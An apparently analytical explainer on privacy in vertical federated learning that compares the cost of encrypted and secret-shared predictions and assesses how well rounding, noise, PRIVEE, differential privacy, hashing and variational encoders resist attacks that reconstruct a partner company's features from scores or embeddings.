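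With a linear model, the parties exchange far less data because they only need to add two encrypted numbers. With a Paillier key of 2,048 bits, each ciphertext takes 512 bytes. The bank and the fintech company each send one to the coordinator, which sends one back. The total is about 1.5 kilobytes per prediction, or 15 MB for 10,000 people, which is 300,000 times less than the neural network needs without batching. Encryption may therefore add little overhead for a bank that can accept a linear model.

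### Why distance dominates the cost of secret sharing

Seo and colleagues timed predictions computed by three parties at different distances, with both the input and the model secret-shared between them. They ran LeNet and the much deeper ResNet-18 on rented cloud machines, one input at a time.

| Location of the three parties | Round trip | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.31 s | 6.2 s |
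| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 0.59 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | about 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 ms | 84 s | 366 s |

Delay explains nearly all of the increase. The LeNet times closely follow a simple rule:

time ≈ 0.25 s + 285 × the slowest round trip

The rule gives 9.4 seconds for London, Paris and Stockholm, where the slowest round trip is 32 ms, and 71.5 seconds for Seoul and Stockholm. ResNet-18 follows a similar rule, with about 6 seconds of computation and 1,200 round trips. These rules are fitted to the measured times and don't count the protocol's actual rounds, but a company can use them to estimate its own times. For example, LeNet would take about 3 seconds if the slowest link had a round trip of 10 ms.

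Each machine had only two virtual processors and 1 GB of memory. More powerful machines would help most when the parties are close together, because computation then takes up most of the time. Between Seoul and Stockholm, faster computation would cut ResNet-18's 310 seconds by at most about 6.

The companies could avoid the delay by renting servers in the same data centre, but one operator would then have physical access to every share. Using separate operators in the same city would be a reasonable compromise, since the table shows little slowdown between zones in Stockholm.

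### Adding more parties

Seo and colleagues also measured how running time grows with the number of computing parties, this time on a single laptop with no network between them. A small fully connected neural network took 72 ms with two parties and 268 ms with five. The time for a small convolutional network rose from 0.47 to 3.3 seconds. Without any protection, both ran in half a millisecond or less.

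Seo and colleagues attribute this growth to the protocol, which needs more arithmetic as the number of shares rises. But the parties also shared the laptop's eight cores and memory, so the increase might be smaller on separate machines.

Batching helped the fully connected network much more than the convolutional one. With two parties, the fully connected network processed 16 inputs in 131 ms, or 8 ms each, which is nine times faster than processing them one at a time. The convolutional network took 4.6 seconds for 16 inputs, or 0.29 seconds each, because it spent most of its time on arithmetic that it had to repeat for every input. Both would gain more over a long-distance link, since the inputs in a batch would share the communication delays.

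Zhang and colleagues' packed secret sharing is designed for larger groups and helps only there. On a long-distance link with 11 parties, LeNet inference took 41 seconds including preparation, compared with 38 seconds for the earlier protocol they tested against. With 63 parties and both protocols secure against three colluders, it took 135 seconds instead of 187, and each party sent 33 MB instead of 172 MB. But vertical systems usually involve only a few data owners, which is why Chen and colleagues stopped at 14 clients.

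A large group can also keep the number of computing parties small. If twenty companies trusted the same three servers not to collude, they could send the servers shares of their features, and the main calculation would need about the same resources as for two companies.

### PRIVEE's comparison with encryption

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Madabushi and colleagues compare the running time of PRIVEE, their method for perturbing confidence scores, with that of two kinds of encryption, and the results strongly favour perturbation.

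| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes | 10,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIVEE | 1.6 ms | 3.8 ms | 12.0 ms | 145.4 ms |
| Order-preserving encryption | 17.2 ms | 52.5 ms | 463.5 ms | 6.95 s |
| Sorting under homomorphic encryption | 7 min | 25 min | 40 min | 106 min |

With 10 classes, perturbation is about 260,000 times faster than homomorphic encryption. With 10,000 classes, it is about 44,000 times faster.

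Madabushi and colleagues generated the scores at random and timed only the processing that follows, so these ratios do not measure how long an encrypted prediction takes. The homomorphic method finds the five highest scores and sorts them without decrypting any of them. This is slow because homomorphic encryption has no direct way to compare two numbers, and sorting takes many comparisons.

If the bank may see the scores, it can decrypt them and sort them itself. Decryption took 7.3 seconds in Chen and colleagues' system, and an ordinary computer can sort 10,000 numbers in a few milliseconds. Encrypted sorting makes sense only when the bank should learn the ranking but not the scores. Even then, a model that only approves or refuses applications needs a single comparison rather than a sort.

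Encrypting scores with order-preserving encryption took 17 ms for 10 classes, rather than minutes. The ciphertexts sort in the same order as the numbers they encrypt, so anyone can rank the classes without a key. Order-preserving encryption therefore hides less than homomorphic encryption.

The methods being compared also protect different things. PRIVEE changes the scores after a trusted coordinator has seen them, and does not hide the companies' intermediate values from that coordinator. A system could use both methods. If the coordinator in Chen and colleagues' protocol perturbed each score after decrypting it, this would add about 1.6 ms to a prediction that already takes 38 seconds. The added time is therefore no reason to leave perturbation out of an encrypted system, though the change to the scores might be a reason.

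### The fastest recent systems

Some cryptographic predictions are now much faster than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. Ma and colleagues used function secret sharing to run BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on a text of 128 tokens. Two servers with one graphics processor (GPU) each took 1.15 seconds. This was over 30 times faster than Chen and colleagues' prediction, with a model about 90,000 times larger.

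Each prediction at this speed used up 13.7 GB of keys, which took 1.1 seconds to generate in advance, and the servers exchanged 0.89 GB of data. At that rate, 10,000 predictions would require 137 TB of keys and 8.9 TB of traffic. Making the input text 16 times as long, from 32 to 512 tokens, increased the time tenfold and the traffic 35-fold.

Ma and colleagues project that the same prediction would take 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network, assuming a link that carries 400 MB per second with a delay of 4 ms. Fenaux and colleagues' wide-area link carried 12.5 MB per second, with ten times the delay. At that speed, just sending 0.89 GB would take 71 seconds. Published wide-area times are therefore directly comparable only when the papers use similar link speeds and delays.

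Private decision trees have also become faster. Xu and colleagues evaluated a forest of 969 trees in about a minute over a wide-area network, with no separate preparation stage. Their system was 3 to 44 times faster than earlier ones on large forests. Their figure of 60 ms per tree is an average over the whole forest. A single tree evaluated alone would probably take longer, because it would have no other trees to share ciphertexts with.

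Fenaux and colleagues made their system faster by running most of the head without cryptography. For the largest model, processing a batch of 64 customers over the long-distance link took 3.1 seconds instead of 139, and traffic fell from 1.7 GB to 19 MB. The servers see part of each embedding in plain form, so the privacy of that part depends on how the companies trained their models.

GPUs and chips designed for homomorphic encryption can speed up the polynomial arithmetic in schemes such as CKKS. By Chen and colleagues' figures, even if new hardware cut the 30.6 seconds for running the network to zero, each prediction would still need 7.3 seconds for decryption. Ten thousand predictions would take about 20 hours instead of 105, or less if the clients also had faster hardware. They would still require sending 4.6 TB, because faster hardware does not make ciphertexts smaller, and it would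 not reduce the network delay due to the distance between the companies.

The table compares these systems by how they divided the input. The times are not directly comparable because the models, machines and networks all differ.

| System | What it ran | Time | Who held the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, homomorphic encryption | Network with 1,198 parameters | 38 s | Three clients, each with some of the features |
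| Fenaux and colleagues, head only on shares | Smallest fraud model, 64 customers, long-distance link | 3.2 s | Three clients, each with some of the transactions |
| Seo and colleagues, secret sharing | LeNet across three European cities | 9.1 s | One party |
| Zhang and colleagues, packed secret sharing | LeNet with 11 parties, long-distance link | 41 s with preparation | Not split by feature |
| Ma and colleagues, function secret sharing | BERT-base on two GPUs | 1.15 s, after preparation | One client |
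| Xu and colleagues, packed encryption and secret sharing | Forest of 969 trees, wide-area network | About 1 min | One client |

Only Chen and colleagues tested the usual vertical case, in which each company has different features of the same record. Fenaux and colleagues tested a case in which clients had the same kinds of features for different transactions by the same customer, and treat it as a new form of the vertical setting.

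The fastest methods should still be useful when features are split, because the servers' work would stay the same. The companies would have the extra work of matching their records. With Ma and colleagues' method, they would also need to keep the model's weights in shares, which Ma and colleagues did not do in their timed tests.

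## Perturbing the prediction before it is released

Whoever computes the prediction, usually the coordinator, can change it before the bank sees it. Servers that compute on shares could also do this.

The applicant in this example has $30,000 on deposit, on a scale that runs to $100,000. The bank's own contribution is 0.4, the weight on deposits is 2 and the exact score is 0.731. The table shows what the bank can work out if it knows the weights and the coordinator's method, assuming it approves anyone with a score above 0.5.

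| What the coordinator releases | What the bank learns about the deposits |
|---|---|
| The exact score, 0.731 | They are $30,000 |
| The score to two decimals, 0.73 | They are between $28,500 and $31,000 |
| The score to one decimal, 0.7 | They are between $11,000 and $35,000 |
| The score plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | An estimate that falls between $7,000 and $60,000 about two-thirds of the time |
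| Only the decision to approve | Nothing, because the bank's own 0.4 is enough for approval |

### Rounding

A bank that treats the rounded score as exact gets the wrong answer:

0.4 + 2x = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

x ≈ 0.22

Its estimate falls from $30,000 to about $22,000. A more careful bank would take into account that the true score was between 0.65 and 0.75, which still rules out three-quarters of the possible range.

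Rounding can disrupt equation solving much more when there are more classes, because the method uses logarithms, which magnify small changes in small scores. In the earlier three-class example, the scores were 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049, and the bank recovered deposits of about 8,000 and a shopping count of about 3. If the coordinator rounds the scores down to 0.86, 0.08 and 0.04, the same equations give deposits of 7,983 and a shopping count of 8, so the deposits are as exposed as before but the shopping estimate is useless. If the coordinator rounds down to one decimal, two of the scores become 0, and the bank cannot write the equations because 0 has no logarithm.

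Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with logistic models on real data. Rounding scores to one decimal made equation solving less accurate than random guessing, while rounding to three decimals made little difference. But the generative attack worked about as well on rounded scores as on exact ones, because rounded scores still show how features and scores vary together across many applicants. A fintech company that tested only equation solving would wrongly conclude that rounding had made its data safe.

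Madabushi and colleagues got a similar result for the generative attack on MNIST, where the error was 0.062 with exact scores and 0.059 with scores rounded to one decimal place. They report that rounding raised the gradient-based attack's error three- to fourfold, but their figures show this only for MNIST, and only when the passive party held a quarter or half of the features. On CIFAR-10 with half the features hidden, the error fell from 0.240 to 0.126, as if less precise scores had helped the attacker.

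### Adding noise to the scores

Jiang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A standard deviation of 0.1 gave a fairly good balance between protection and accuracy. Prediction scores only range from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 obscures them.

Even the middle setting changes some decisions. An applicant with a score of 0.622 would fall below the threshold of 0.5 about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for an applicant with 0.731. The noise therefore mostly affects borderline applicants, for whom an accurate score matters most.

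Noise can also produce impossible scores, such as 1.05. Rassouli and colleagues avoid this by adding the noise to the weighted sums before the coordinator turns them into probabilities. In the example, the total is 1.0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the released score usually lies between 0.62 and 0.82. To solve for deposits, the bank divides by the weight of 2, which halves the noise, so its estimate is typically off by 0.25, or $25,000.

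When there are several classes, it matters how the coordinator distributes the noise among them. Rassouli and colleagues show that noise adds the following to the error of equation solving:

Tr(A⁺JSJᵀA⁺ᵀ)/d

As before, A contains the differences between the fintech company's weights for neighbouring classes, and d is the number of hidden features. J is the matrix that subtracts neighbouring sums, and S describes the size of the noise and how it correlates across classes. For a fixed total amount of noise, the coordinator adds the most error by putting all of it into the one combination of classes to which the bank's equations are most sensitive. If the total variance is α, the added error is then s²α/d, where s is the largest singular value of A⁺J. This assumes the bank accepts any solution to the noisy equations, including negative deposits; the added error would be smaller if it rejected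 impossible answers.

### Compressing the scores with a purifier

A purifier is an autoencoder, a neural network that passes its input through a narrow layer and is trained to reconstruct it. Jiang and colleagues used a narrow layer with half as many units as there are classes. This layer removes much of the detail about an individual applicant but usually preserves the predicted class, so applicants in the same class get similar scores.

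The original purifier needed real confidence scores for training, which nobody has before the joint model exists. Jiang and colleagues instead trained it on random numbers, which gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than training on real scores. They also dropped the original training term that penalised changes in the predicted class, because the purifier preserved accuracy well enough without it.

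There is no guarantee of how much information a purifier removes. In a two-class model, the two scores add up to 1, so either one determines the other, and the purifier could pass both through its narrow layer intact. A bank with a copy of the purifier could also attach it to the end of the joint model and search for features whose purified scores match the ones it received. This would work with the gradient-based attack because an autoencoder is an ordinary neural network. Jiang and colleagues do not describe a test of this adapted attack.

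### Releasing only the ranking or the label

The coordinator can go further and use order-preserving encryption, which reveals only the ranking of the class scores. Madabushi and colleagues tested a version that also hides whether two scores are equal. This version left the model's accuracy unchanged and raised the generative attack's error on MNIST from 0.062 to 0.280. With only two classes, the ranking contains the same information as the label.

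Releasing only the label is the harshest option, but it can still reveal information about an applicant. Suppose another applicant's age and income contribute −0.8 to the total, and the system approves the application. The fintech company's part must then exceed 0.8, so with a weight of 2 the applicant has over $40,000 on deposit. The path restriction attack on decision trees also needs only the label.

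A label alone may not give the bank enough information. Rassouli and colleagues consider a bank that can approve only a limited number of requests. If two applicants have approval scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the bank should give priority to the second, but it can't tell them apart if it sees only their labels.

Luo and colleagues suggest checking each prediction before releasing it. If the parties compute scores inside a secure enclave, the enclave can also run the known attacks on each score and withhold it if it would reveal too much about any party's features. This could slow predictions considerably, and it would miss any attack not programmed into the enclave.

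### How the simpler methods compare

Jiang and colleagues compared rounding, noise, purification and label-only release on four datasets, with the passive party holding half the features. They tested logistic models and neural networks against attackers with and without the passive party's weights. Noise of 0.1, purification and label-only release worked best.

The evaluations measured usefulness by how often the predicted class was correct, which favours some of these methods. Releasing only the label cannot lower this figure, but it would badly affect a bank that needs the scores to rank its applicants.

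Jiang and colleagues measured privacy by training a separate classifier on the passive party's features. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier gave the reconstructed features the same label as the real ones. They acknowledge that this can understate the risk. If the features have little to do with the label, the classifier is close to guessing, and even a good reconstruction can count as a failure.

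### Why differential privacy fits badly

Differential privacy would replace such tests with a proof, but Luo and colleagues consider it unsuitable for predictions because the output would have to be nearly the same for every applicant.

For example, suppose a system satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and approves its strongest applicant 90% of the time. It refuses that applicant 10% of the time, so it can refuse anyone else at most 0.1 × e, or 27%, of the time. Even the weakest applicant would have at least a 73% chance of approval.

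The guarantee could be limited to the fintech company's features, since the bank already knows its own. The score could then vary freely with age and income but hardly at all with deposits, so the bank would be paying for data that barely affected its decisions.

A more promising reply is to hide small differences well and large ones less well. In this weaker guarantee, the protection depends on the distance between two records x and x′:

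Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·distance(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Suppose the coordinator adds noise to the total from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.5. A $5,000 difference in deposits moves the total by 0.1, which changes the probability of any output by at most 22%, so the bank would struggle to tell $30,000 from $35,000. The probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 55 between an applicant with no deposits and one with $100,000, so the score still helps to separate them. The bank's estimate of the deposits would be off by $25,000 on average. However, the noise would reverse the approval of the applicant with a total of 1.0 about 7% of the time.

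The differential privacy that Madabushi and colleagues tested is closer to this weaker form. They set the noise by assuming that changing the input moves the scores by at most 0.1, but replacing a whole record could move a score from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Their guarantee therefore covers only changes with a small effect on the scores. Even so, the standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.97 at ε = 0.5 and 0.69 at ε = 0.7, far more than the 0.1 that worked well for Jiang and colleagues.

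**Differentially private training is a separate technique.** It limits how much the finished model reveals about the people in its training data. Jiang and colleagues trained models this way at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10, then attacked their predictions. At ε = 10, the training did not stop the attack. Smaller values made the attack less accurate but also harmed the model. The guarantee covers past customers whose records were used to train the model, but the bank is trying to learn about a new applicant. A vendor's claim that its model has differential privacy therefore does not establish whether the model's scores expose that applicant's features.

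### How PRIVEE changes the scores

PRIVEE changes the sizes of the scores while keeping their order. For K classes, the basic version, PRIVEE-U, works as follows:

1. The coordinator ranks the scores from lowest to highest.
2. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals and matches them to the scores, with the lowest interval for the lowest score.
3. For each class j, it draws a random number u_j from the matching interval.
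4. It releases p_j = c_j(1 + σu_j) − 2/K in place of the score c_j.

The scale σ sets the strength of the perturbation. Madabushi and colleagues calculate σ as 0.48/ρ, where the operator chooses ρ, so ρ = 0.1 gives a scale of 4.8.

Suppose the scores are 0.2 for refusal and 0.8 for approval. The coordinator draws 0.4 from the lower interval and 0.9 from the upper one. At a scale of 4.8, it releases

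refusal: 0.2 × (1 + 4.8 × 0.4) − 1 = −0.416

approval: 0.8 × (1 + 4.8 × 0.9) − 1 = 3.256

These are no longer probabilities, but approval still ranks first. Madabushi and colleagues prove that this always happens. For any two classes with c_i > c_j, the constant 2/K cancels and the gap between the released values is

p_i − p_j = (c_i − c_j) + σ(c_i·u_i − c_j·u_j)

Both terms are positive because class i has the higher score and draws its random number from a higher interval. The predicted class therefore never changes, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

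PRIVEE-U+ gives each class its own scale. It preserves the order as long as higher-scoring classes never get smaller scales. Madabushi and colleagues recommend it when there are many classes, because the intervals in PRIVEE-U then become very narrow.

They also prove a limit on how much PRIVEE-U distorts the distances between score vectors, but the theorem requires a scale below about 0.41. Their tests used values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.90, which correspond to scales of at least 0.53, so the theorem covers none of those settings. A bank that needs the distances between scores as well as their order should not rely on it.

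### PRIVEE's reported results

The table shows the generative attack's reconstruction error when the passive party held 25% of the features. Adult is a dataset of census records used to predict income.

| Dataset | No defence | Rounded to one decimal | Order-preserving encryption | DP noise, ε = 0.5 | PRIVEE-U | PRIVEE-U+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.280 | 0.896 | 19.07 | 2.72 |
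| CIFAR-10 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.374 | 0.990 | 11.52 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.140 | 0.013 | 0.329 | 0.944 | 1.69 | 2.65 |
| Drive | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.381 | 1.082 | 19.25 | 2.70 |
| Adult | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.264 | 1.181 | 5.50 | 4.83 |

On MNIST, PRIVEE-U multiplied the error by about 300 without changing any predicted class. Taken at face value, this makes it far better than every other method. But several of the numbers are inconsistent:

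- **Undefended error on MNIST.** It is 0.062 in the main results, but between 3.8 and 5.4 in a test that varied the number of participants.
- **Error with PRIVEE-U on MNIST.** With 25 participants and ρ = 0.1, it is 18.1 in one set of results and 5.5 in another.
- **Rounding on CIFAR-100.** It appears to make the attack ten times more accurate. The error with rounding was about 0.013 however many features were hidden, which suggests that the undefended figure of 0.140 is wrong.
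- **Accuracy under DP noise.** Madabushi and colleagues write that the noise substantially reduces accuracy, but the changes they list have mixed signs. One is a gain of about 60 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where the model started at 71%.

It is also unclear what the errors measure. Madabushi and colleagues define them as errors in the reconstructed features, but in their appendix they describe the gradient-based attack's results as errors in the confidence scores. The same question arises for the generative attack when DP noise is added. At ε = 0.5, the standard formula gives noise with a variance of 0.94. Adding this to the undefended error on Drive gives 1.08, which matches the reported 1.082. On Adult, the sum is 1.17 and the reported error is 1.181. Such close matches would be surprising if the noise affected the result only by misleading an attack, and they suggest that some of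 the reported error may be the noise that the coordinator added.

### Why a larger error does not mean more privacy

Even if the figures are correct, an error of 19 does not show that PRIVEE protects the features 300 times better. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, guessing ½ is never off by more than ½, so the squared error is at most 0.25. An attacker with an error of 19 would do far better by ignoring the scores and guessing ½. PRIVEE has misled that attacker, but it has not hidden more than releasing no scores would.

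Luo et al. and Jiang et al. both scaled their features to between 0 and 1. Madabushi et al. do not state their scale, but their gradient-based attack restricts its guesses to this range. Their reported error of 20.6 on MNIST is hard to explain, because the error could not exceed 1 if the true features were also in this range.

A scheme from Rassouli and colleagues shows how easily a defence can inflate this measure. The fintech company trains on features with their signs reversed, or equivalently tells the bank that the weight on deposits is −2 instead of 2. The scores stay the same. The bank solves its equation and gets deposits of −0.3 instead of 0.3, so the squared error rises from 0 to 0.36. But deposits on this scale cannot be negative, so a bank that noticed the minus sign could remove it and recover the exact figure. The scheme also allows more complicated transformations, which would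 be harder to spot, but the company would still have to keep the transformation secret.

A fair test would assume that the attacker knows which defence is in use, discards impossible guesses and falls back on the best guess it could make without the score. Under perfect protection, the score would not help the attacker improve on that guess. If MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, guessing an all-black image gives an error of about 0.11, so a defence can raise a sensible attacker's error from 0.062 to at most about 0.11.

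### What one PRIVEE release reveals

An attacker who knows how PRIVEE works can partly undo it. The order of the released values shows which interval each random number came from. Madabushi and colleagues prove that the true score must therefore lie between

(p_j + 2/K)/(1 + σU_j) and (p_j + 2/K)/(1 + σL_j)

where L_j and U_j are the ends of the interval. They present this as evidence of ambiguity, because many different scores could have produced the same released values. But it also tells the attacker how to narrow the possibilities.

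The released values in the example were −0.416 and 3.256. Madabushi and colleagues do not work out this case, but applying their theorem gives

refusal: at least 0.584/3.4 ≈ 0.172

approval: at least 4.256/5.8 ≈ 0.734

The two scores add up to 1, so the refusal score can be at most 1 − 0.734 = 0.266. A single release has narrowed its range to 0.172–0.266, and the true value is 0.2.

From this, its own contribution of 0.4 and a weight of 2, the bank can work out that the deposits are between $31,000 and $59,000. The true figure is about $49,000. If the coordinator had rounded the approval score to 0.8 instead, the range would have been $35,000 to $67,000, so in this example rounding to one decimal hides slightly more than PRIVEE does. Other random draws would give different ranges.

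More classes make the problem worse. With 100 classes and a scale of 4.8, the upper limit of each score's interval is at most 5% above the lower limit. The bank could then estimate every score closely and try an equation-solving attack. Madabushi and colleagues did not test that attack because it needs the unperturbed scores, but close estimates might be enough for a rough solution.

PRIVEE is also a poor fit for a bank that has to choose between applicants. It preserves the order of the classes for each applicant but can change the order of the applicants. At the same scale, an approval score of 0.7 can become anything from 1.38 to 3.06, and a score of 0.8 anything from 1.72 to 3.64, so the weaker applicant may appear stronger. For a decision with two classes, the bank can rely only on the label. The coordinator might as well release the label alone, which would reveal less.

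### Repeated queries and query budgets

The bank can average out fresh Gaussian noise by asking about the same applicant many times. The error falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of queries, so 100 queries reduce a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.01.

PRIVEE-U gives way faster. Its random numbers come from an interval with a known lower end, and among many draws one will probably be close to that end. Madabushi and colleagues propose an attack that takes the smallest value released for each class and assumes that it came from the lowest possible draw:

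estimated score = (smallest p_j + 2/K)/(1 + σL_j)

The expected error is

c_j·σ/(K(1 + σL_j)(T + 1))

so it falls roughly as 1/T. For the refusal score of 0.2, at a scale of 4.8, it is 0.24 after one query, 0.048 after nine and 0.005 after 99. Madabushi and colleagues simulated up to 1,000 queries on one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image, and the errors closely followed the formula. A larger scale makes the attacker's error larger at first, but does not stop it from approaching zero.

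They use this result to calculate a query budget, the number of times the coordinator may answer for the same input. To keep the chance of an estimate within δ of the true score to at most q, the number of queries must satisfy

T ≤ ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − κδ), where κ = K(1 + σL_j)/(c_j·σ)

If the coordinator wants at most a 50% chance that the bank gets within 0.05 of the refusal score, the formula allows six queries. With a 10% limit, the coordinator cannot answer any queries, because a single answer already carries a 10.4% risk.

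These budgets are too generous against an attacker who uses both classes, because the formula assumes that the attacker looks at each class separately and ignores that the scores add up to 1. In the earlier example, one release confined the refusal score to between 0.172 and 0.266, so a guess of the midpoint, 0.219, is certain to be within 0.05 of the true score.

The coordinator could store its first answer and return it whenever the bank repeats a request. This stops the bank from averaging out the noise as long as the inputs stay the same. But a bank may rescore its customers every month, and a customer's income can change while their deposits do not. Each month's answer would then come with fresh noise and give the bank another range for the same deposits, and the true figure must lie where all the ranges overlap.

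Repeating an identical request reveals nothing new under rounding or label-only release, but a dishonest bank can learn more by changing its own inputs. In the example, the fintech company's part of the total is between 0 and 2. The bank could submit a false income that makes its own part −1. If the system refuses the application, the fintech company's part is at most 1, and the deposits are no more than $50,000. Each further request can halve the remaining range, so after ten requests the bank knows the deposits to within about $100.

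The coordinator and the fintech company should therefore count all requests about the same person, not just identical ones.

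## Perturbing the intermediate values instead of encrypting them

The fintech company can also perturb its embedding before sending it to the bank or the coordinator. This needs far less computation than encryption or secret sharing, which could hide the embedding completely. However, the recipient still gets a usable version of the embedding and can try to reconstruct the applicant's features from it.

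Perturbing the embedding has two advantages over perturbing the score. The company adds the noise itself, so it does not have to trust a coordinator to do it. And because the bank computes the score from the perturbed embedding, the score cannot reveal more about the applicant's deposits than that embedding does.

### How an attacker inverts an embedding

An embedding usually contains much more information than a score. A two-class score gives the bank one equation, whereas a neural network might turn a dozen features into an embedding of 100 numbers.

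One way to invert an embedding is to train a decoder, a network that maps embeddings back to features. The bank collects the features x and embeddings h of some people and trains the decoder g to minimise ‖g(h) − x‖². It then applies g to a new applicant's embedding to estimate their features. The bank does not need the fintech company's weights.

In *UIFV*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on predictions. They split each dataset's features equally between two parties, trained a joint model on 80% of the records and attacked the other 20%. The passive party's network produced 100 numbers per person. A categorical feature counted as recovered if the guess was correct, and a numerical one if the guess was off by no more than 10% of the feature's range, for example $10,000 on a deposit scale that runs to $100,000. The table shows the share of features recovered from the Bank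 dataset, census records (Income) and Taiwanese credit card customers' records (Credit).

| What the attacker has | Bank | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records, and their embeddings on request | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Similar records only | 95.7% | 80.8% | 96.0% |
| Embeddings on request, but only for made-up records | 66.2% | 94.8% | 44.3% |
| A few leaked records with their embeddings | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.8% |
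| Random guessing | 21.0% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

The attacker in the first row needs the passive party to process records the attacker supplies, which a fintech company could refuse to do. An attacker with leaked records doesn't need the passive party's cooperation. In a separate test on images, Yang and colleagues got reasonable reconstructions from as few as eight images.

These percentages probably overstate how much the embedding reveals. As in the tests on scores, random guessing is a weak baseline, because amounts of money tend to cluster at the low end of their range. The second row also suggests that some features were easy to guess, since that attacker trained a stand-in for the passive party's network using only labels, and such a stand-in need not arrange its embedding like the real one.

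The other approach works like Jiang and colleagues' gradient search, but looks for an input that matches the embedding instead of the score. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, using a stand-in for the passive party's network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the reconstructed images had a structural similarity of 0.34 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The similarity rose to 0.52 when the active party had no features of its own.

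### Clipping and Gaussian noise

To get differential privacy, the fintech company must first limit how far apart two applicants' embeddings can be. It can do this by clipping, which shrinks any embedding longer than a limit C to length C. Two clipped embeddings are then at most Δ = 2C apart. Sun, Duan and colleagues, in *Exploiting Internal Randomness for Privacy in Vertical Federated Learning*, give the standard formula, which rearranges to

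σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that the company adds to each number. The standard proof covers only values of ε below 1.

Suppose C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The square root is 4.84, so σ = 2 × 4.84/0.5 ≈ 19.4. In an embedding of 16 numbers with length 1, a typical number is about 0.25, so the noise is 78 times larger. With 64 numbers, a typical number is 0.125 and the noise is 155 times larger.

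Limiting each number separately gives the same ratios. If every number must lie between −1 and 1, two embeddings of m numbers can be 2√m apart, so the company needs noise of 78 for 16 numbers and 155 for 64.

The bank's part of the model can combine the numbers to reduce the effect of the noise, but only up to a point. With noise of 19.4, it would tell two opposite embeddings of length 1 apart only 52% of the time, even if it used only the most informative direction. With noise of 0.5, it would succeed 98% of the time, but ε would be about 24, which allows the probability of an output to differ between two applicants by a factor of more than 10 billion. The same conflict between accuracy and privacy makes differential privacy a poor fit for final scores.

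Adding noise without clipping gives no such guarantee, and the amount of noise is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the embedding. When Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings at the highest level they tested, the attacker who had similar records and could obtain embeddings on request still recovered 98.1% of the Credit features.

As with noisy scores, the bank can average out fresh noise over repeated requests unless the fintech company stores and reuses each noisy embedding.

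### Rounding and hashing

In *Integer Is Enough*, Qiu, Pu and colleagues argue that the floating-point numbers in an embedding carry more detail than the prediction needs. They round each number to the nearest integer, which cuts its storage from 32 bits to 8 and suits Paillier encryption. Rounding would normally stop the network from learning, because a small change to a number usually leaves the rounded value the same. So during training they pass the correction signal back as if the rounding had not happened.

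When each embedding had 16 numbers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.7% with rounding and 75.3% without. Keeping only the sign of each number lowered accuracy to 70.1%.

The privacy claim in *Integer Is Enough* is much weaker. The paper includes no reconstruction attack, and sixteen 8-bit integers have far more possible combinations than there are people. The paper also argues that rounding satisfies differential privacy because it would absorb a small amount of hypothetical noise, but rounding is deterministic. If two applicants' embeddings round to different integers, an output that is certain for one is impossible for the other, so the guarantee fails for any δ below 1.

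Hashing discards much more information. *HashVFL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the sign of each number and uses just enough signs to give every class its own code, so ten classes need four bits. Before taking the signs, the system shifts each number so that it is positive for about half the records, which makes each bit as informative as possible. Training also pushes records of the same class towards a shared code.

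This limits what any attacker can learn from the embedding. Four bits can sort applicants into at most 16 groups, and repeating a query gives the same code. For a decision with two classes, the fintech company would send a single bit. Even so, if the company's only feature were whether an applicant had ever defaulted on a loan, that bit could reveal it exactly.

Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 97.8% on MNIST and from 76.2% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10. It rose from 50.3% to 69.3% on a dataset of company bankruptcies, but the undefended model there had done no better than chance on balanced data.

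To test the defence, the researchers gave an attacker the passive party's model and the code for a class, and had the attacker search for a matching image. They judged that the images found for MNIST contained no meaningful information with 4-, 8- or 16-bit codes. The code can still expose the predicted class to a coordinator that is not supposed to know it. Someone who saw only one party's 16-bit code could infer the correct MNIST label 85% of the time, compared with 95% from the original embedding.

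### Variational encoders

A variational encoder learns how much noise to add. For each applicant, it produces a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the embedding, then sends values drawn at random from those distributions. Training balances accurate predictions against keeping the distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

Kang and colleagues tested a module of this kind, called PRECODE, against their image search. The similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.02, and the model lost only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

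Sun and colleagues tried to measure the privacy such an encoder provides. They compare only applicants with the same label, since the party that receives the prediction learns the label anyway. For each label, they find the largest distance Δ between any two mean embeddings in the data and the smallest amount of noise σ. They then calculate

ε = (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

They call the result distance-based empirical local differential privacy. Across four datasets, Δ/σ ranged from 0.1 to 2.1, and they report an average ε of about 6.4 with δ = 2⁻³².

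This figure is not a guarantee, because differential privacy has to cover the worst case, and the largest measured ratio gives an ε of about 14. Both values are outside the range the standard proof covers. A new applicant may also be further from the others than anyone in the data.

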